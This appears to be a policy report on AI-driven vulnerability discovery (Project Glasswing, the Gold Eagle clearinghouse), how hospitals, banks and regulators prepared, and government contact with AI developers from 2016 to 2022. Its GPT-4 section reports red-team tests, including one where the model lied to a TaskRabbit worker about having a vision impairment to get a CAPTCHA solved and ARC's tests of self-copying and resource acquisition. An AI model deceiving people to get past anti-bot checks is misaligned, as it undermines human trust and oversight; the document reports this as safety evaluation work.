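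Many of the flaws are less urgent than the headlines suggest. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard gave 421. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, but in every version far more flaws were found than repaired.

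Nobody knows how many users have installed the 629 patches, but Verizon's annual study of security breaches suggests that installation can be slow. In 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that the US government knew attackers were using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. Delay is especially dangerous once a patch is published, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

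### How much the new model added

Mythos Preview may have sped up the first stage less than Glasswing's totals suggest. In June the research organisation Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on two skills, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of using the flaw in an attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear jump in exploit building. Across about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

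It was unclear how much Mythos Preview helped in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws mattered, both of which save reviewers' time.

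If earlier models could already find many of these flaws, software companies could have started looking for them without Mythos Preview. But they had less reason to hurry while few attackers could turn a flaw into a working exploit. They learned from the announcement that more attackers would soon be able to do so.

### Hospitals, small banks and utilities

Most hospitals and water companies buy their software, so they cannot search its code for flaws or write patches. They have to wait for the supplier to release a patch, then test it and find a time to install it. They therefore depend on other people's access to a model, and their systems are among the slowest to be fixed.

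Awesome Capital's *Anthropic's Mythos has hospitals on edge* (2026) points out that hospitals take a long time to patch their systems and often run old software that its makers no longer support. That software may never get a patch. The sector was also late to join the preparations. A hospital executive in Florida noticed that the first list of Glasswing partners included no healthcare organizations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. In August the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit standards body, brought together nearly 100 health and industry leaders to write guidance on the cyber risks of frontier models. Healthcare Dive reported that they aimed to publish it by the end of 2026, more than six months after Fable 5's release.

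Power stations and water plants have a harder problem because the computers that control their machinery may run unchanged for decades, and operators cannot simply restart them to install an update. Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* adds that these systems used to be safer because they were separate from office networks, but the two increasingly share login and remote-access services. An operator who can't patch a controller can still separate it from the office network, which does not require a frontier model.

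Small banks usually rent their main systems from a few large suppliers. One repair by a supplier can therefore protect hundreds of banks, but they all stay exposed until the supplier makes it.

The White House order of June 2026 gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But at a hospital with two computer technicians, a powerful scanner may mainly add to the list of problems they have no time to fix.

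### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the same order was meant to speed up repairs. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check the flaws they found, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

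On 14 July the government launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate repairs of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Reports come in through a system at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, the group that chipmakers left out of the Spectre and Meltdown repairs. Software sorts and ranks the reports, and the centre's analysts take the important ones to whoever can fix them. Gold Eagle does not order companies to make repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

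At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found in interviews with security experts that it was still unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, thought that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that the clearinghouse had enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

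Other experts objected to the design. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of an AI coding security company, argued that private companies were already doing the job well, and that Congress had assigned the government's role to CISA, which the administration has since cut back. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software company Chainguard had all started their own coordination projects. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favoured the existing decentralised practice, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it to the software's maintainers.

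The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are attacking, so it can tell an overworked maintainer which of forty flaws to fix first, and tell a water company what to do if no patch exists. This would help most at the slowest stages of the process, whereas another search for flaws would add to the number waiting to be fixed.

Companies also have to be willing to report their weaknesses. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank that does so to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. This is a particular problem with the Treasury in charge, because one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks.

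### What financial regulators did

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks that Friday. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*.

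The Bank of England put Anthropic's Mythos model on the agenda of an existing group in which banks and officials plan for disruptions. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the financial conduct regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would attend. On 22 April the group declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The industry made this assessment of itself quickly, and British banks could not test it against the model, which they still could not use in mid-July, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

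Banks in the euro area were in a similar position. Large US banks had the model from the start, but in late April Anthropic was still planning to extend access to European banks soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly urged the EU to demand access, arguing that banks could not otherwise test their systems realistically. The Next Web reported that the European Central Bank questioned banks' chief risk officers about their preparations. In mid-May the banks were still waiting for access, and OpenAI had written to the European Commission and member states offering help (Payment Expert, 2026).

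The June expansion reached organisations in at least fourteen countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and India. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen from press reports. Britain is not among them, though the list may be incomplete. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that broad access could itself endanger the financial system if banks could not deal with everything the model found, according to *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days*. The backlog in open-source repairs suggests that this concern was reasonable.

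Written rules took longer than meetings, and the OCC did not publish a framework for supervising banks' use of AI until November, seven months after the first alarm. On 1 December, leaders from four US financial regulators assured Congress that they were watching the threat closely. But Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, noted that an intruder had got into part of the Treasury's financial crimes network only the week before. The regulators described new staff, planned spending and close contact with banks. Congress cannot tell from this whether banks now install patches faster, which would be the most direct measure of what the early warning achieved.

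### Schools, employers and elections

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, schools had almost nothing ready. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities that spring and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. Schools caught up slowly. The research organisation RAND found that 23% of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023, and 48% a year later.

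Some early remedies also failed. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text. In the company's own tests, it caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so a teacher who relied on it could have missed most of the cheating and accused an innocent pupil. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

Employers were not much better prepared. In a McKinsey survey from April 2023, only 21% of respondents whose organisations used AI reported a policy on how employees could use generative AI. Samsung banned such tools in May 2023, after staff put confidential code into ChatGPT. Two years later, Gallup found that 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 30% said their employer had guidelines or a formal policy. The two surveys covered different groups, so they do not measure a trend.

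Slow preparation did less harm to workers than it might have. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The result covers only one country and the chatbots of the time, but it suggests that employers had a couple of years to adapt after the release.

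Election authorities had a fixed date to prepare for and some rules already in place. California and Texas had passed laws against deceptive political deepfakes in 2019, and about 20 states had such laws by the US election of November 2024. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law already restricted calls with AI-generated voices. After considering a rule on AI in campaign advertising for more than a year, the Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write one, because existing law against misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology used.

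Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European elections of 2024, but no evidence that this content changed a result. Most of the damage officials feared did not happen, so it is hard to know how much their preparations helped.

### Preparations that needed the model

Much of this work could have started with a general warning, well before anyone outside the developer had the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a passable school essay in 2020, so a teacher did not need early access to ChatGPT to plan more exams in class. The need for access depends on the job:

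| Who prepares | What they could do after a general warning | What access to the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Change assignments, write rules, train teachers | A trial of detection tools on the new model's writing |
| Employers | Tell staff which information to keep out of chatbots | Evidence of which tasks the model does well |
| Election authorities | Set disclosure rules, plan replies to fake calls | Samples of realistic fakes for testing detectors |
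| Software companies | Hire reviewers, release patches faster | A search of their own code |
| Hospitals and utilities | List old equipment, isolate it, practise working without it | Little, unless they write their own software |
| Bank supervisors | Ask banks how fast they install patches | A realistic attack to test the answers |

Early access to ChatGPT would have helped schools most by letting them test the detection tools. A few weeks of trials could have shown that the tools were unreliable before teachers started to trust them. Most of their other preparations required time and staff.

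People can easily ignore a general warning. Security specialists had been telling organisations to patch faster for years, yet the organisations in Verizon's study got slower. The heads of America's largest banks went to Washington in April 2026 because a company had described a specific model that could break into software they used. Giving a few organisations access can therefore help others too, if it produces a warning specific enough to act on. A hospital director would find it harder to ignore a supplier's notice that testers had broken into the hospital's patient-records system than another report about AI and hacking.

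### Giving defenders access first

Giving defenders a model first helps the most people when the early users make software that others depend on. Mozilla's 271 repairs protected every Firefox user who installed the update, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner. A bank that uses the model to repair systems only it runs protects only itself and its customers. A government that chooses partners jointly with a developer can considerably reduce the unfairness of early access by putting the makers of shared software first. Many of the partners added in June make such software.

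Those repairs can also leave slow organisations worse off for a while. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it and attack whoever has not installed it. They can now produce an exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A hospital that takes three months to update might have been safer during that time if nobody had found the flaw. In the lead-time model, a hospital is ready only when it has installed the patch, so the weeks its supplier spends writing the patch do little to make it ready. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. That is about the median time organisations take to install a patch, so roughly half of them would still be exposed when the details are published.

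Leaks are another drawback. The partners used a hosted model and never held its weights, so the most sensitive information they could leak was about unrepaired flaws. Anthropic keeps these details secret and publishes only a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later use to check that nobody has altered the record. Gold Eagle collects reports from many sources in a central system. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Moving reports out of that system as soon as a maintainer has them would limit the loss, but only if the maintainer can fix the flaw quickly.

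Unequal access between countries is harder to remedy because Washington now has a say in who gets the strongest models, which Constantin says it exercises through Gold Eagle. Fluid Attacks reports that after the export controls ended, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still arranging wider access for Glasswing partners. A foreign bank that builds its defences around an American model has to allow for losing it at short notice. Epoch AI's finding implies that banks without Mythos Preview could still use public models to look for many of the same flaws. However, they had less chance to learn whether an attacker could combine those flaws into a successful break-in.

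Everyone outside the programme also has to wait. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations in eight weeks, and at that rate reaching even 100,000 would take more than 75 years. A programme of selected partners can protect widely used software, but only a wide release will get the tools to everyone else. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse.

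## Contact between governments and AI developers, 2016 to 2022

Governments and AI developers were in regular contact between 2016 and 2022. Officials invited companies to workshops, bought their software, appointed their executives to a national commission and met their lobbyists. A few politicians watched demonstrations of systems the public could not yet use, and some governments helped build large models. But there is no public record that any government tested a leading language model for dangers before its release.

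| Episode | Who was in contact | Subject | What officials saw before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | White House science office, companies, researchers | The future of AI in general | Nothing on record |
| Project Maven, 2017–2019 | Pentagon and Google | Software to analyse drone footage | The software the Pentagon was buying |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Former officials, researchers and technology executives | Military use and competition with China | Nothing on record |
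| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, Congress, defence and intelligence policymakers | Misuse, especially disinformation | Discussions, but no test on record |
| DALL-E, 2021 | OpenAI and US lawmakers | Image generation | A demonstration |
| Draft EU AI Act, 2022 | OpenAI and EU officials | Which systems should count as high-risk | Nothing on record |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | OpenAI, members of Congress, Iceland's government | The model's abilities, and its Icelandic | A preview in Washington, and training by Icelandic volunteers |

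### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops on AI and received 161 responses to a request for information. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by MIRI, a research institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, reprints some of the responses. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on AI that follows its users' values, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Alex Kozak of X, Google's sister company for experimental projects, pointed officials to a list of technical safety problems that Google researchers had helped to write. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre dismissed fears of rogue AI as hypothetical.

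The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) made 23 recommendations. In the twelfth, the council asked companies to keep the government "updated on the general progress of AI in industry", including whether any milestones were likely soon. Under the tenth, a committee of federal agencies would watch for milestones and report to senior officials. Its members included the NSA, the CIA and the departments of education and homeland security.

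The recommendation therefore had a recipient but no reporting trigger, deadline or penalty. It also concerned general progress, so a company could have followed it without mentioning a particular model. President Obama left office three months later, and no reporting scheme is known to have resulted.

The milestones were fairly good. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of sign that general AI might be approaching. One was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house. Another was a single method that replaced several specialised ones. The third was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to pick up another quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed a good deal of the second and third in 2020, since it could translate, summarise and write simple code after seeing a few examples. Officials using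 the list would have had reason to contact OpenAI that summer.

Most AI laboratories still announced and published their findings in 2016, but the council also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made them more secretive. By 2023 OpenAI would not disclose even the size of GPT-4, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4*.

The council thought that AI with broad abilities equal to a person's was very unlikely within 20 years, and that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Most of the field agreed. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, praised the council for "wisely" setting those concerns aside. He saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

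Officials were more alert to AI in cybersecurity. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which programs found and patched software flaws without human help. It then published all the code the programs had produced. The council expected such tools to make security work much cheaper. The contest gave governments a fairly specific early warning to prepare hospitals for automated hacking, almost ten years before Mythos Preview.

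### Project Maven and the national security commission

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage, and Google became one of its contractors. After Google's role became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other work with governments and armed forces, including cybersecurity and search and rescue.

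Under Maven, the Pentagon was buying software from Google, so it could examine that software but not Google's other research. Google's withdrawal ended a working relationship between its engineers and defence officials, but there had been no government testing of new models for it to end.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. The vice chair was Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary. Serving executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were also members. The Amazon executive was Andy Jassy, who took the warning about Fable 5 to the Trump administration in 2026.

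The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence brought together people who ran AI companies and people who had run defence agencies for longer than any other body in these years. In its final report of more than 700 pages, published in March 2021, the commission called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Its recommendations on testing dealt mainly with systems that national security agencies would use themselves, and did not cover chatbots for the public.

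The executives knew a lot about what their companies were developing, but they advised on national policy and had no duty to report on unreleased products. Their companies also sold services to the government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had to sue before the commission opened its records and meetings to the public.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did over the next nine months.

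| Released in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Four outside partners studied the larger versions of the model before their public release. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's writing, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. Partners either signed a legal agreement to receive the model or used it through a secure connection. Negotiating these agreements took a long time, so OpenAI published a generic version for others to reuse.

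None of the four partners was a government agency, but OpenAI's staff discussed misuse with defence and intelligence policymakers. Solaiman and colleagues say these discussions helped inform the release decisions. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, spoke at the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. In June 2019 he testified to the House Intelligence Committee about AI-generated media, while OpenAI was still holding back the two largest versions. Several governments also experimented with GPT-2, though OpenAI did not name them or say which versions they used. Officials therefore knew that a stronger model existed and why its developer was worried. Several journalists had seen the full model at work by the day of the announcement, but the record does not show that any official had.

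OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and found some discussion but no serious attempts, mostly from people who understood little about the technology. It could not watch hostile states in the same way and needed governments' help, acknowledging that they and specialist companies were better equipped to do this. The company also expected to have to alert those affected if it found real misuse, but it left open when and how.

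Critics objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the model was an ordinary advance and that OpenAI's warnings had created a scare. Others argued that secrecy prevented independent researchers from checking OpenAI's claims, and that people learn to distrust fakes only once fakes are common. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, partly to show that outsiders could copy it. They put the cost at about $50,000. By then OpenAI had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months, and withholding its own until November added little.

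The staged release of GPT-2 still produced useful evidence and a working example. OpenAI's partners had months to study the model, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* finds that substantial research on a model's social effects can take from several weeks to years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a study led by Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors help decide who gets early access, because testers chosen by a company may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. No government set up such a board. OpenAI restricted GPT-2 itself and told officials about it, seven years before the US government asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6.

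### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020. In June it began giving selected users access through an API, which let their own software use the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could vet applicants, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021.

Outside researchers tested GPT-3, but again none of the known testers worked for a government. The Middlebury centre found that the model was better than GPT-2 at producing extremist writing. A team led by Ben Buchanan at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied GPT-3's use for disinformation.

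Some of this knowledge reached the Biden White House through Buchanan, who had studied GPT-3 closely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Buchanan to help with AI policy. The article also notes complaints of a conflict of interest, because a major investor in Anthropic had funded a non-profit with ties to both men.

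In 2021 OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). OpenAI never opened that first version to the public, so the lawmakers saw a model before any wide release. But a company chooses what to show in a demonstration, and the lawmakers could not spend a week trying to make DALL-E produce something harmful, as a tester would.

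Elsewhere, governments were more closely involved because they helped pay for the models. French research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. An international group of researchers used it in 2022 to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and published the weights that July. In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by the city and the science ministry, announced an even larger model, WuDao 2.0, in June 2021. Officials in both countries could have learned about these models well before release, but they were involved as research sponsors, and there is no public evidence that a security agency tested either model.

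### A proposal to measure AI from outside

By 2021 some researchers thought that governments should stop relying on what companies chose to tell them. Jess Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, made this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They complained that officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to test AI products on the market, follow research papers and standard tests of ability, and track which industries were adopting AI.

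Their argument depended on AI progress being partly predictable. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used. A government that followed these could get a rough idea of what future models would be able to do. Deepfakes and other technologies that were then surprising policymakers had been in development for years.

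NIST, the US agency that would later house CAISI, was already examining some unreleased AI by 2019. That year it published the results of tests on more than a hundred face-recognition systems, along with about 1,200 pages of technical detail on individual systems. Many of the systems worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Developers had submitted them voluntarily, and some were prototypes that were not necessarily on sale. Face recognition is much easier to test than a model that can write about anything, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and nobody had an equally simple test for such a model.

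Whittlestone and Clark were two of the strongest advocates of government measurement of AI, and one of them worked at a leading developer, but they did not propose testing models before release. In a footnote to their proposal, they explained that governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get.

They predicted that without such measurement, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". ChatGPT appeared 15 months later. Officials who had tried GPT-3 could have foreseen a product like ChatGPT, but they would not have known when it would be released or known about GPT-4.

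### Rules in Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so software that marked exams or screened job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. A general-purpose model did not clearly fit any category, because its developer does not know which of these tasks a customer will use it for. EU governments started adding text on general-purpose systems later that year. They agreed on their version of the law on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT.

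In June 2022, three OpenAI representatives met European Commission staff working on the EU's AI Act. According to the official record, which Time magazine obtained and The Verge Today quotes, the representatives worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent EU officials an unpublished paper arguing that GPT-3 was not "a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could use it in risky ways.

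*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) presents the contact as an attempt to weaken the law while OpenAI was publicly calling for stronger safeguards. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for the paper, and that it explained how the company deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the contact may have been both a briefing and lobbying.

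For anyone trying to prepare, the paper's date matters more than its motive, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the month before. The public passages discuss GPT-3, which was by then more than two years old. If the rest of the paper was similar, EU officials were deciding how to regulate general-purpose AI based on a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

China's regulators had gone further. In January 2022 they published draft rules on "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They completed the rules on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's launch, and announced them in December. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and required companies to label synthetic media that might mislead people and to check users' identities. They explicitly covered software that writes articles or holds conversations.

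China's rules also included an early form of control before release. A company launching a new product that could influence public opinion had to carry out a security assessment. It also had to file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, but could do so up to ten working days after the service started. In August 2023, China began requiring companies to obtain a filing number before launching a chatbot. But when ChatGPT appeared, China already had a rule that applied to chatbots and a regulator used to asking companies about their algorithms. In August 2022, that regulator had published a first list of 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Most of them recommended videos, products or news, so officials would have learned little about large language models from the list.

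No government is known to have had advance notice of ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman demonstrated it to more than 20 US lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol after its public release.

### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company recruited more than 50 outside experts from August 2022, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, disinformation, law and education. The experts tried to make early versions do harmful things, then tried again after OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI paid one of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, for the work, according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023).

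In one test of GPT-4, an expert connected the model to tools that could search chemistry papers, look up molecules and check whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the model found similar chemicals that were for sale. The expert then tried to buy one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the chemical arrived at the expert's home. It was unclear whether the supplier had relied on the expert's university connection or made a mistake. Either way, a government office that polices chemical sales could have acted on the finding without seeing the model.

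The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources. In one test, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were not effective at copying themselves. But ARC could not give the model extra training for the task or test the final version, which was better in some of the relevant ways. The GPT-4 Technical Report states that ARC would need to do both before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

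OpenAI also studied questions that governments usually handle. It examined GPT-4's likely effect on international stability and asked expert forecasters whether the launch would push rivals to hurry. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce that pressure, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

The report describes the expert testers as researchers and industry professionals, and it names no government agency. It lists them without their employers, so one of them could have worked for a government. There is no record of a weapons agency checking the model's answers about nuclear technology, which the NNSA later did for Claude.

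Two people came close to being exceptions. The report thanks Matheny for comments on drafts, but he had left the White House two months before GPT-4 finished training. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has written that he had early access to GPT-4 from September 2022, while he was also on President Biden's council of science advisers. But his access came through Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and there is no public sign that he briefed the president's staff about it.

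At an off-the-record breakfast in January 2023, Altman answered questions from members of Congress about GPT-4 and told them that it had better security features, according to The New York Times. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) reports that in other meetings that week he explained what ChatGPT could and could not do, and said that OpenAI was on the way to artificial general intelligence. The lawmakers therefore learned of GPT-4 about seven weeks before its release. They had no institute that could test it, and because the breakfast was off the record, they could not easily pass on a warning to schools or employers.

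Iceland's government was the only one that took an active part in developing GPT-4. Its president and ministers had met Altman in the United States in spring 2022, and they wanted AI to help preserve Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. In the last weeks before release, 40 volunteers working through a language technology company, Miðeind, helped to train the model, according to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023). According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, GPT-4 produced four answers to a question, a volunteer chose the best and corrected it, and OpenAI used the corrections for further training. This took as few as 100 examples, whereas an earlier attempt to improve GPT-3 with 300,000 examples had disappointed Miðeind.

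The project shows that OpenAI could give people working with a government access to an unreleased model within a year of a first meeting. But the Icelanders wanted the model's grammar improved, and nobody had asked them to look for dangers. OpenAI counted the project as one of six special projects for the launch. The other partners were businesses and non-profits, including the bank Morgan Stanley and the language-learning company Duolingo.

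Members of the public also used GPT-4 before its official release. According to Wikipedia, Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but did not confirm this until the day OpenAI announced the model. For five weeks, people who tried Bing, including any government officials, did not know they were using a new frontier model.

ARC's experience eventually reached governments. In April 2024 its founder, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at the new US institute. ARC's testing team became METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026.

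## Why there was so little collaboration before 2022

There is no public record of a government asking to test an unreleased language model for dangers before 2022, or of a developer turning down such a request. The usual explanations for why officials did not ask and developers did not offer are low expectations, a shortage of technical staff, missing legal powers, commercial incentives, distrust and a deliberate policy of restraint.

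### Low expectations

Before 2022, AI researchers expected human-level AI in roughly 2060, and an official who shared that expectation had little reason to spend that year's budget on testing chatbots. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares three surveys that asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 had both come out in between.

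Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had asked 296 researchers a similar question for *Forecasting AI Progress* in late 2019, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The researchers' answer was also 2060. For 49 people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, the date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Those who were asked for the chance by a fixed year gave answers that implied 34 years. The surveys are therefore poor forecasts, but they are good evidence of what an official would have heard from experts at the time.

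Near-term forecasts were often too low as well. In a contest that began in August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the end of June 2022, but the best model solved 50%.

But preparing for fake news or automated hacking did not require believing in human-level AI, and forecasts for some nearer milestones were quickly moving earlier. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. Zhang and colleagues found that by 2019 that date had moved up to 2034. Some people at the developers expected much more. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalls that OpenAI's staff saw from GPT-2 that they could build stronger models just by making it bigger. He writes that outsiders took them for clueless young people making claims about a world they did not understand. An official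 in 2019 had no obvious reason to believe this small group over most of the field.

### Too few technical staff

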